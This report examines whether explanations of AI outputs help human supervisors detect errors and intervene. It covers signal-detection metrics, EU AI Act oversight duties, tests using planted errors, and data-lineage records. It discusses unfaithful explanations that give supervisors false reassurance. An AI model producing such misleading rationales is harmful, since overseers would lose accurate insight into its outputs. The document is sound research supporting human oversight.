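# Do explanations of AI decisions help human supervisors decide when to intervene?

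## What a supervisor on the loop does, and what explanations are meant to add

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system and can step in when something goes wrong. Organisations use it where software does risky work, such as reading medical scans, grading exams, screening job applicants or driving cars. The supervisors usually know the work well, often because they used to do it by hand, but know little about the model that now does it. For example, a radiologist can recognise a brain haemorrhage on a scan without knowing why a neural network gave that scan a high score.

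In this field, an explanation is information beyond the output itself about where the output came from or why the system produced it, such as a highlighted region on a scan, a link to a source, a paragraph of reasons, or a log of steps. Developers offer explanations on the theory that a supervisor who understands an output will know better when to overrule it. Researchers can test that theory, but the right test depends on the supervisor's job.

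### A gate or a switch

People use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, sometimes for the same arrangement. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them with a causal test, based on what happens to a decision process's outputs if the human does nothing. She is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no output can take effect without her contribution. She is on the loop, and works as a switch, if outputs take effect by default but she can prevent, modify or override them.

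Asking a supervisor to approve a decision and giving her the chance to veto it can look almost identical on a screen. Baum and Laux compare two neighbouring levels on an influential scale of automation. At the fifth level, the computer acts if the human approves. At the sixth, it acts unless she objects within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has, because her silence now counts as approval.

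By this test, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if the person signs everything unread. A supervisor on the loop who checks an output and leaves it alone because it is sound has not affected that output, but her watching still matters because she would have stopped a bad one. An attentive supervisor and a sleeping one therefore leave the same record as long as the system makes no mistakes.

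Supervisors on the loop also differ in when they can act. A synchronous supervisor watches in real time and can intervene before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux include batch review here if the organisation holds the outputs back until the review is over, because the supervisor can still intervene on each output, however long the delay. An asynchronous supervisor reads logs every day or audits every week, and changes the system's later behaviour, for instance by adjusting parameters or ordering retraining. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves. If she could not revise them, Baum and Laux would call this design rather than supervision. Undoing a decision that has already taken effect, such as reopening a wrongly closed account, is an ordinary part of supervisory work but does not clearly fit any of these modes.

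Baum and Laux apply the distinction to an automated car. The car needs the driver's confirmation for each lane change, chooses its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is therefore in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, so she is not a synchronous supervisor of it, even if she has the power to override it. She can still be an anticipatory supervisor if the car lets her adjust the sensitivity or the distance at which the brakes trigger.

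The answer depends on how one defines the process, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. If the process is changing lanes, the car needs her confirmation to proceed. If the process is driving, the car continues in its lane whether she confirms or not, which may be dangerous if a lorry has stopped ahead. The test still works, but one must first specify the output in question, because "the driver is in the loop" has no definite meaning otherwise.

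The car example also shows that the time a supervisor has to use an explanation depends on the decision. A lane change can wait while the driver reads why the car proposes it. She has perhaps a minute or two to consider a new route. In emergency braking, the car stops before she can receive an explanation, so the explanation can only help her decide afterwards whether to move the threshold.

Gates and switches also differ in whether the supervisor is prompted to act, which affects how far one can trust the research. At a gate, she sees every case, and the process halts until she answers. At a switch, she gets no prompt and has to notice when to act, possibly after hours of watching the system work well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that most work on helping users understand AI comes from the wider study of decisions that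 humans and AI make together, where the human typically has the last word on each case. Such work provides evidence about gates, and applying it to switches takes further argument each time.

### From watching to stepping in

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the supervisor's work as a control loop in which the supervisor monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and returns to monitoring. The paper includes interpretation in monitoring, but this report treats it as a separate step because most explanations are meant to support it.

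Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Usually, radiologists or emergency doctors look at the flags and the images and make the diagnosis themselves, which puts them in the loop. The researchers note that fully automated triage could run with minimal human involvement. In a hospital that worked that way, the tool would sort the scans and issue its reports by default while a radiologist watched.

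She monitors by looking for signs that the tool has missed a bleed or flagged a healthy brain. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which she picks up cues and gathers evidence until she has enough to justify acting. The cues must be available to her, and they aren't when they arrive late or are scattered across several systems. She must also notice them, which a poor interface or too little time prevents. Then she must interpret them correctly, which depends partly on her prior beliefs and on how serious she thinks a mistake would be. Gaube and colleagues list explanations as a source of cues, along with logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts, and also mention explanatory tools as an aid to interpretation.

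Assessing the risk is a separate judgement, because some errors are harmless. A false alarm does little harm if a doctor is about to examine the patient anyway, but a missed bleed can kill. The radiologist judges the danger to the individual patient, while a clinical safety officer in the same hospital looks across many patients to judge whether the tool leads to too much or too little treatment.

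Next she decides whether to override the output. Overriding a wrong output is a correct intervention, while overriding a right one is needless. If she lets a wrong output stand, she has missed an error. An explanation could increase correct interventions just by making her more suspicious of every output, so researchers distinguish between the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and a general readiness to intervene.

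In the example, she intervenes by changing the report. People further up can intervene more broadly. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and notify the vendor. All of these interventions require authority and skill, and they must be feasible given the time and cost involved. Any effect the explanation has mostly comes before this stage.

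### What an explanation can and cannot supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a supervisor must meet for her supervision to work. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Fitting intentions means that she actually wants to do the job. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

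Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If the wire to the stop button is broken, a supervisor may know when to intervene and want to, but lack the power to do it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it. She lacks self-control in their sense, however good the information on her screen. They also describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rejections by a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when fairness requires inviting someone who looks weaker on paper, and her intentions may then no longer suit her role as supervisor.

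Explanations bear on the second condition, epistemic access. In their overview of what usually helps or hinders supervisors, Sterz and colleagues link the understandability of a system only to this condition. They include explanations of outputs, what-if analyses and log files under understandability. Epistemic access also covers knowing which interventions exist, what each would lead to, and sometimes which legal or social norms apply, and a highlighted region on a scan shows none of that. The links in the overview come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of them need considerable empirical research. A very engaging explanation might, for instance, help a supervisor stay awake, though it is unlikely to make up for a badly designed job.

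Supervisors seem to want both to understand the AI and to have a better job. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system that had graded student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Their requirements included insight into the AI's capabilities and decision process, a clear role, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other supervisors. The workshops are good evidence of what people in the role ask for, but they don't show whether meeting these requirements would help supervisors catch more grading errors.

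### Kinds of explanation, and two ways they can mislead

Explanations differ in what they let a supervisor check. Some show what an output was based on. Data lineage, also called provenance, records where the data came from and what was done to it. With that record, the radiologist could discover that the tool had processed last year's scan. A source link points from a statement in generated text to the passage or record that is supposed to support it. If a draft report mentions an earlier stroke, the link should open the note that records the stroke.

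Others concern how the model arrived at its output. A feature attribution scores or highlights each part of the input by how much it contributed, as in a heat map over the scan. Explanation by similar cases shows earlier cases like the present one, with their known outcomes. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, now usually generated by a language model.

The supervisor of a system that runs continuously needs to follow events as well as judge single outputs. A transparency display is an operator's screen that shows an automated system's goals, the factors it weighed and the results it projects. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, and a trace is the readable record of its plan, actions and comments.

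Any of these explanations may or may not be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose the haemorrhage tool has learned that scans from the emergency department's own scanner tend to show bleeding, and it gives a high score because of a mark that this scanner leaves on the image. A rationale that cites a bright patch in the left temporal lobe would be unfaithful, even if it made medical sense and the patient did have a bleed there. Faithfulness is therefore separate from plausibility and from whether the output is right. A faithful explanation would reveal that the tool relied on the scanner's mark, even when the output was correct, which would help a supervisor decide whether to keep the tool running.

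How much a rationale's faithfulness matters depends on what the supervisor is checking. If the rationale points her to a bright patch in an image and she can judge the patch herself, she can check the output even if the rationale misdescribes the model's reasoning. But if she can't judge the patch and relies on the rationale to assess whether the model reasoned well, an unfaithful rationale gives her false reassurance.

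The second danger is automation bias, a person's tendency to use an automated system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for supervisors to turn their attention to other tasks. After a long run without trouble, this shift of attention can turn into carelessness. The usual measure of the damage is overreliance, which means going along with the AI when it is wrong.

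An explanation might break this habit by giving the supervisor something concrete to check. It might equally reinforce the habit, because reading an explanation feels like checking. Baum and Laux raise a related worry about supervisors who come to rely on a system's own representations in their thinking, such as an intensive-care clinician who learned to judge which patients are in danger from the warning system she oversees. They argue that effective supervision requires judgement at least partly independent of the system. Most explanations are further output from the same system, so a supervisor who relies on them may become less independent while feeling better informed.

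### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text in force since 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must enable supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

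- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
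- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not contain the word "explanation". An explanation tool is one possible way to help supervisors interpret output correctly, and a provider who achieved this by other means would also satisfy the wording. On automation bias, the law requires that supervisors be aware of it, which is much less than requiring that they resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets the Act's term as overtrust in AI outputs, which is narrower than the psychological concept, in which the supervisor stops looking for other information. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list mentions the output but not the input, though a supervisor may need to understand the input just as much. Data lineage would meet that need.

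Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the AI Act with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A perfunctory gate could satisfy that wording, but effective oversight under the AI Act, on their account, requires a switch and a person prepared to use it. However, Article 14 also includes a requirement that counts as a gate by Baum and Laux's own test. For remote biometric identification, it forbids any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

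Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must separately assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers some of what an explanation cannot provide, but Sterz and colleagues observe that little in the law corresponds directly to motivation.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards among other reasons. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market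 by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### The assumption behind explanations

Explanations are meant to help supervisors understand the AI's decisions, which should help them detect errors and so intervene better. In the hospital, the heat map shows the radiologist that the tool has reacted to a harmless calcification, so she recognises the alarm as false and corrects the report before anyone treats the patient.

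Any of these steps can fail. She may look at the heat map and learn nothing about the model, or learn something untrue. She may understand how the tool works in general but miss the one scan it got wrong, because nothing drew her attention to it. She may spot the error too late, or lack the authority to change the report. And if the heat map makes her distrust the tool in general, she will correct more false alarms but also cancel more true ones. Gaube and colleagues, reviewing the obstacles to oversight, conclude that neither explainability nor transparency guarantees meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. That leaves open how often all the steps succeed, for which kinds of explanation, and whether they succeed for a person at a switch as well as for one at a gate.

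## Measuring whether an explanation improves interventions

To find out whether an explanation helps, a researcher needs to know whether each output was right and whether the supervisor intervened, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | She intervenes | She lets it stand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is wrong | correct intervention | missed error |
| Output is right | needless intervention | correct acceptance |

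Two rates summarize the table: H, the share of wrong outputs on which the supervisor intervenes, and F, the share of right outputs on which she intervenes. An explanation clearly helps if it raises H without changing F, or lowers F without changing H. Often both rates rise or fall together, which could mean that her judgement has improved or just that she has become more or less willing to intervene.

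### Separating skill from readiness

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a supervisor tells wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily she intervenes. It assumes that each output looks wrong to her to some degree, and that she intervenes when this passes a cut-off she sets. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between those averages.

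d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A supervisor with a d' of 0 intervenes on correct outputs as often as on wrong ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means she is quick to intervene.

The article on signal detection in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, shows why percent correct is a poor substitute. Two people take a memory test with old and new faces. One is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces but also to half of the new ones, and so scores only 74% overall. Both have a d' of about 2. They remember equally well, and the second is just readier to say "old". (Anyone comparing studies should check the sign of c, since the tables in that article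 drop the minus.)

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for supervisors of AI. They count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, which makes scoring harder. A later scan can show whether a patient had a bleed, but to score unfairness the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. A supervisor who holds a different standard will then appear unable to detect errors.

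In the table above, catching a wrong output is a hit in signal detection terms, but many automation studies, including some with operators of uninhabited vehicles, use "hit" for accepting correct advice. Under that convention d' stays the same but c changes sign, so the same operator may be called "liberal" in one paper and "conservative" in another.

A supervisor on the loop may also fail to intervene because she never looked at the output. Suppose that when she is attentive she catches 80% of wrong outputs and spoils 10% of right ones, which gives a d' of 2.12. If she attends to only half of the outputs, those rates fall to 40% and 5%, and her d' falls to 1.39. The lower d' makes her look worse at judging outputs, though her judgement hasn't changed. A study of a switch therefore has to record which outputs she opened.

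### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. Each intervention either corrects a wrong output or makes a correct one wrong.

| | AI alone | Supervisor without explanations | Supervisor with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct interventions | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| Missed errors | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Needless interventions | 0 | 90 | 45 |
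| Final errors | 100 | 140 | 110 |
| H | | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| F | | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| d' | | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| c | | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs 10 and a needless intervention 1 | 1,000 | 590 | 695 |

The explanations made the supervisor more reluctant to intervene but barely changed d', which measures how well she distinguishes the AI's errors from its correct decisions. Final errors fell from 140 to 110, and the share of her interventions that were warranted rose from 36% to 44%. A developer could truthfully report both improvements, but she also missed 65 errors instead of 50. An instruction to intervene less often could have had the same effect.

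In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided, and others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation and cues about its uncertainty. Compared with unaided work, the recommendation alone lowered the response criterion (c) by 0.19, and the recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither sensitivity (d') nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the change in c.

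That experiment is evidence about gates, because the participants made every decision themselves. In it, c measures the participants' readiness to see a theme, not their readiness to overrule the AI. Each person made only 20 judgments, ten of them in training, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in d'. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, since knowledge of the task predicted d' but not c. But their participants were lay people recruited online, so the finding applies to people who are good at word puzzles, not to professional experts.

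Explanations can also increase unnecessary interventions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human supervisors and had them approve or reject restaurant recommendations. Some recommendations contained a planted error, and the review that exposed it was always on screen. The models caught almost every error, but as the accompanying explanation of the work became more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in bias (the tendency to reject) rather than in discrimination (the ability to tell correct recommendations from flawed ones). Their data can't cleanly separate the two, because when almost every error is caught, the measures of discrimination (d′) and bias (c) both depend almost entirely on the rate of wrongful rejections.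 Separating them requires planted errors that are hard enough for supervisors to miss some.

### When she ought to intervene

Whether the change in the worked example is good or bad depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, given everything the supervisor knows about it. Write Cm for the cost of a missed error and Cn for the cost of a needless intervention. If she lets the output stand, the expected cost is p × Cm. If she intervenes, it is (1 − p) × Cn. She should therefore intervene when

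p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cn, which is the same as p > Cn/(Cn + Cm).

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its framework with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day brings a loss of 50, and getting caught in the rain without it brings a loss of 100. By the same formula, one should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one in three.

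When a missed error causes ten times the loss of a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening is a 1/11 chance of error, or about 9%. A supervisor who follows it will often overrule outputs that are probably right. In the example, 10% of outputs are wrong, so even a supervisor who couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones would do slightly better to intervene on everything than on nothing. The total loss would be 900 instead of 1,000.

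The same costs determine the best cut-off for someone who can partly tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the standard signal detection result, in which the payoffs and the frequency of each kind of case determine the likelihood ratio at which to act. Here that ratio is 900/100 × 1/10, or 0.9, so the supervisor should intervene whenever the evidence is at least 0.9 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With a d' of 1.28, she would stop roughly three-quarters of the wrong outputs and 29% of the right ones, for a total cost just under 500. She was therefore already too reluctant to intervene before she had explanations, and the explanations moved her further from the best cut-off.

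These measurements require agreement before the test on how many needless interventions are as bad as one missed error. Otherwise a developer can pick the ratio that makes the result look best. In the example, explanations lead to 15 more missed errors and 45 fewer needless interventions, so they look helpful at a ratio of one to one and harmful at ten to one. The break-even ratio is three to one. The threshold also ignores the time that checking takes, which may outweigh the benefit of preventing errors.

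### What to compare it with

Supervisors look worst when compared with the AI alone. In the worked example, the AI alone makes 100 errors, fewer than the supervised system with or without explanations. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this as a common result in radiology, baggage screening and face matching, where people with a highly accurate AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI by itself. Those people mostly review each case before a decision takes effect. The comparison is, if anything, more natural for a supervisor on the loop, because the AI keeps running alone when she stops paying attention.

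A supervisor needs a lot of skill to reduce the number of errors when the AI is already good. If both kinds of mistake count equally, a supervisor with a d' of 1.28 and a perfectly placed cut-off would lower the total in the example only from 100 to about 94. But if a missed error counts ten times as much as a needless intervention, the AI alone has the worst total in the table. Researchers should score the AI alone with the same weights as the other conditions before they conclude that human supervision makes the results worse.

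A human-alone group shows whether people can do the task without the AI, and whether they know things it doesn't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically give their own answer and then see the AI's. This provides a human baseline without a separate group, but it makes people form an independent view first, which someone watching a running system rarely does.

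To isolate an explanation's effect, researchers need a comparison group that sees the AI's output without the explanation. If the comparison group has no AI at all, the measured effect includes whatever the AI's accuracy contributed. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define an explanation's behavioral value as the difference it makes to people's decisions under random assignment. In their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and heat maps that highlighted words at random by 7. The random heat maps contained no information about the model, so part of the benefit presumably came from something else, perhaps closer reading. It therefore seems worth including a group that sees a sham explanation.

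Guo and colleagues also estimate how much an explanation could achieve before anybody tests it. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of evidence relates to the truth. The theoretic value is how much better this person does with the full case than with only the base rates. The human-complementary value is how much can still be gained beyond the information already in people's unaided decisions. They reanalysed a second experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without any explanations.

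They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's input and prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed only from those two. Real supervisors don't extract everything from a scan, so a heat map may still help them by making up for what they miss. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in outside information. For example, a lineage record showing that the tool had processed last year's scan could help even an ideal radiologist if the scan didn't show its date.

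This approach can improve explanations as well as grade them. Guo, Wu and colleagues built a feature attribution that shows which parts of the input contain information that people's own decisions missed. In an online experiment, showing people both this and an ordinary attribution reduced their errors, relative to working alone, by more than showing them only the ordinary one. The participants again made the decisions themselves, so how a monitor would use it is still unknown.

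### Why trust and satisfaction will not do

Asking supervisors whether they trust the system or like the explanations takes much less work than any of this. But trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis point out that it can't show whether someone followed the AI on the right cases. A person may trust a system and accept its mistakes, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Measuring how often supervisors follow the AI can't show whether they followed it on the right cases either. In the worked example, the supervisor accepts 92% of outputs after she gets explanations, up from 86%, and a researcher who treated agreement as success would count that as progress.

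Their review covers 22 studies, all of which measured how participants responded to correct and incorrect advice. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so there is very little direct evidence about people who know the subject matter, as supervisors of high-risk systems are supposed to.

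Most work on explanations doesn't test them on people, so such distinctions don't arise. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and read the 253 papers that matched. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had not tested their method on people, and 128 had, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

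The figure is probably too low. The search required a word like "human" or "user" next to one like "test", "trial" or "interview". "Study" wasn't on the list, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would mean only 7%. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found that one in five included an evaluation with users. So the true share could be well above 1%, depending on which papers one counts, but it would still be small.

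The quality of the tests is perhaps the bigger worry. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many tested tools meant for doctors or pilots on students. Many also asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which doesn't measure H or F.

### Testing supervisors on the job

A company can test whether its supervisors catch errors by planting some. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of test with checklists. With a checklist, an auditor can confirm that a supervisor has heard about automation bias and has a stop button, but not whether she would press it. In the test they describe, supervisors monitor a system for a set period while observers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

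1. Define the output, what counts as an error, and the latest moment at which an intervention still helps. Fix the costs of both kinds of mistake now.
2. Collect inputs on which the system has really gone wrong, and have independent experts confirm the right answer. Replay them through the system so that each error comes with the explanation it would normally have. If a tester edits the output by hand, the mismatch with the explanation may give the error away.
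3. Assign supervisors or shifts at random to work with explanations, without them, or with sham ones. Keep everything else on the screen the same.
4. Mix the planted errors into ordinary work. Tell supervisors that tests occur but not when, and make sure that a planted output can't reach a patient or customer if she misses it.
5. Log which outputs she opens, when she intervenes, what she changes and why. Chen and colleagues separately counted rejections that named the actual fault, which guards against rewarding a supervisor who objects to everything.
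6. Have experts check a random sample of the ordinary outputs too, including those she let stand. Some will contain errors that nobody planted, and without this sample F is guesswork.
7. Calculate H, F, d', c and total cost, and set them beside the AI alone.

A supervisor who catches all of 25 planted errors has an H of 1, for which z is undefined. The usual remedy, according to OECS, is to count half an error as missed and use 24.5/25, or 0.98. If many supervisors need this remedy, the test is too easy. The formulas also assume that a supervisor's impressions of right outputs vary as much as her impressions of wrong ones. A researcher can drop that assumption by asking her how confident she is in each judgement and calculating how well her confidence ranks wrong outputs above right ones.

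Such tests take a lot of work, mainly because errors are rare. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong outputs on which supervisors correctly intervene from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), a researcher needs about 385 wrong outputs in each group. If 2% of outputs are wrong, each group must work through about 19,250 outputs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about four times as many. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, for instance after an update to the system or a change of staff.

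Even these numbers are enough only if every judgement comes from a different person. Judgements by the same supervisor tend to be similar, because some people are sharper or more suspicious than others. If each supervisor judges 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, each group needs about 1,120 judgements from 56 people, instead of 385. Having every supervisor work both with and without explanations would reduce the number needed, but what they learn from the explanations would still affect their judgements after the explanations are removed.

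Planting more errors shortens the test but can change how closely supervisors watch. At an error rate of 10%, each group would need only 3,850 outputs to include 385 errors. However, a supervisor who meets an error in every ten outputs has good reason to stay alert, while one who meets an error in every fifty may have stopped looking. A test with many errors can show whether an explanation helps a supervisor judge an output she is already examining. To find out whether she would have examined it at all, the researcher has to keep errors about as rare as they are in the real job, which makes the test longer.

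## Tracing a decision back to its data

Wrong input data can lead an AI system to make a bad decision even when the model has no fault. If a benefits office's system receives an income of zero for someone who earns €2,000 a month, it will probably pay that person too much. Supervisors are well placed to catch this kind of error because they need to understand claimants and their paperwork to spot it, not neural networks. But they also need to see which data the system used and where it came from, which a lineage record can show.

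### What a lineage record holds

A common vocabulary for such records is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published in 2013. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, an income figure or a finished decision. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when software imports a file or runs a model. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. In the benefits office, the record of one decision might read:

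- Scoring run 88 (activity) produced the decision on claim 4417 (entity).
- The run used an annual income of €24,000 (entity).
- A conversion step (activity) produced that figure from a monthly income of €2,000 (entity).
- An import at 02:10 on 3 March (activity) took the monthly income from a payroll file (entity).
- The tax authority (agent) supplied the file, and the office's data team (agent) ran the import.

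With an audit trail, a supervisor can trace the decision back to the payroll file and see whom to ask about it. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes this kind of trail and requires it to capture enough detail to support every explanation the organisation wants to give. For example, a display can't show whether the import succeeded if nobody logged it.

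For systems that act on their own decisions, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the chain beyond the decision to the action, its effects and the feedback that follows. They call this "decision–action lineage", which is their own term, not a standard one. The longer chain would help a supervisor on the loop, who may have to reverse a payment as well as correct a figure.

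Input lineage shows which data the system used in one case, such as the income figure for a particular claimant. Training-data lineage shows which past claims the developers trained the model on, who labelled them, and which years and regions they came from. A supervisor who finds a wrong input can correct the decision in front of her. If she learns that the developers used only claims from employees, she has reason to doubt every decision about a self-employed person, but she still doesn't know which of those decisions are wrong.

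The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publishes guidance on explaining AI decisions. *Task 3* of that guidance asks organisations to make clear which data they used to train a model, which to test it and which they held out. It also asks for a record of every update to the model and how the update affects the outputs. For unconventional data, it covers individual inputs. If a credit-risk system uses GPS location, for example, the metadata must indicate what the location is meant to reveal about the person. A supervisor could use this information, because she can judge whether someone's location has any bearing on their credit even if she can't judge the model.

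### What a supervisor can check without knowing the model

| Check | What the record must contain | An error it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right person or object | The identifiers that the software used to match records | The income belongs to another claimant with the same name |
| Date of last update | When the source last changed the value | The income dates from before the claimant lost her job |
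| Missing or default values | Whether the source supplied the value or the software filled it in | A zero stands for "no answer" |
| Transformations | Each step, its result and any failure | The software treated a monthly salary as an annual one |
| Intended use | The people and purposes the developers designed the system for | The claimant is self-employed and the system is for employees |

Each check combines a recorded fact with something the supervisor knows from her work. She may see that an income figure is seven months old, but she has to know that a seasonal worker's income will have changed since then. She also needs to see when the source last updated the figure. Software can fetch a figure this morning that the source last updated two years ago, and a display that gives only this morning's date would mislead her.

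Transformations are probably the hardest item to check, because the steps often exist only as code. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web analytics. A chatbot reports that 31.30% of an online shop's users in South Africa leave between filling a cart and starting to pay. A product manager can't tell whether this means 31% of all visitors or 31% of those with something in their cart. The recorded steps show that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and that the chatbot subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.30% is therefore a share of all mobile visitors. Among those who had filled a cart, about 47% left, which sounds like a more serious problem.

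Lineage can thus expose stale, missing, mismatched or corrupted data. It helps much less when the data is sound. A system may draw a bad inference from good data, for instance by treating a correct history of short jobs as a sign of fraud. It may also have the wrong objective. If the office wanted accurate payments but the developers trained the model to keep payments low, the lineage of every input will still look correct. Accurate records can also be biased as a set. If inspectors visited some neighbourhoods more often than others, they will have found more violations there, and a model trained on those records will overestimate the risk in those neighbourhoods. Training-data lineage might hint at this if it includes how the inspectors chose whom to visit.

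Unlike many other explanations, lineage comes from the data pipeline rather than the model, so it gives the supervisor evidence that is at least partly independent of the system she oversees. However, it shows only what the system received, so she would need something like a feature attribution to find out which inputs influenced the output.

### A failed income feed

Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims overnight, and the payments go out in the morning unless a supervisor holds them. An income data feed fails, and the software records an income of zero for 300 of the claimants.

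Without a lineage record, she might read a random sample of 100 claims. The chance that it includes at least one of the 300 is about 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. That sounds reassuring, but she still has to recognise the error, and zero is an ordinary income for someone claiming benefits. If another 2,000 claimants really have no income, her sample will contain about twenty true zeros and three false ones. Let r be the chance that she recognises a false zero when she reads the claim. Her chance of catching at least one is then

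1 − (1 − 0.03r)¹⁰⁰

This is 78% if she recognises half of the false zeros, 45% if she recognises a fifth, and 26% if she recognises a tenth. If she catches one, she has found one claim out of 300.

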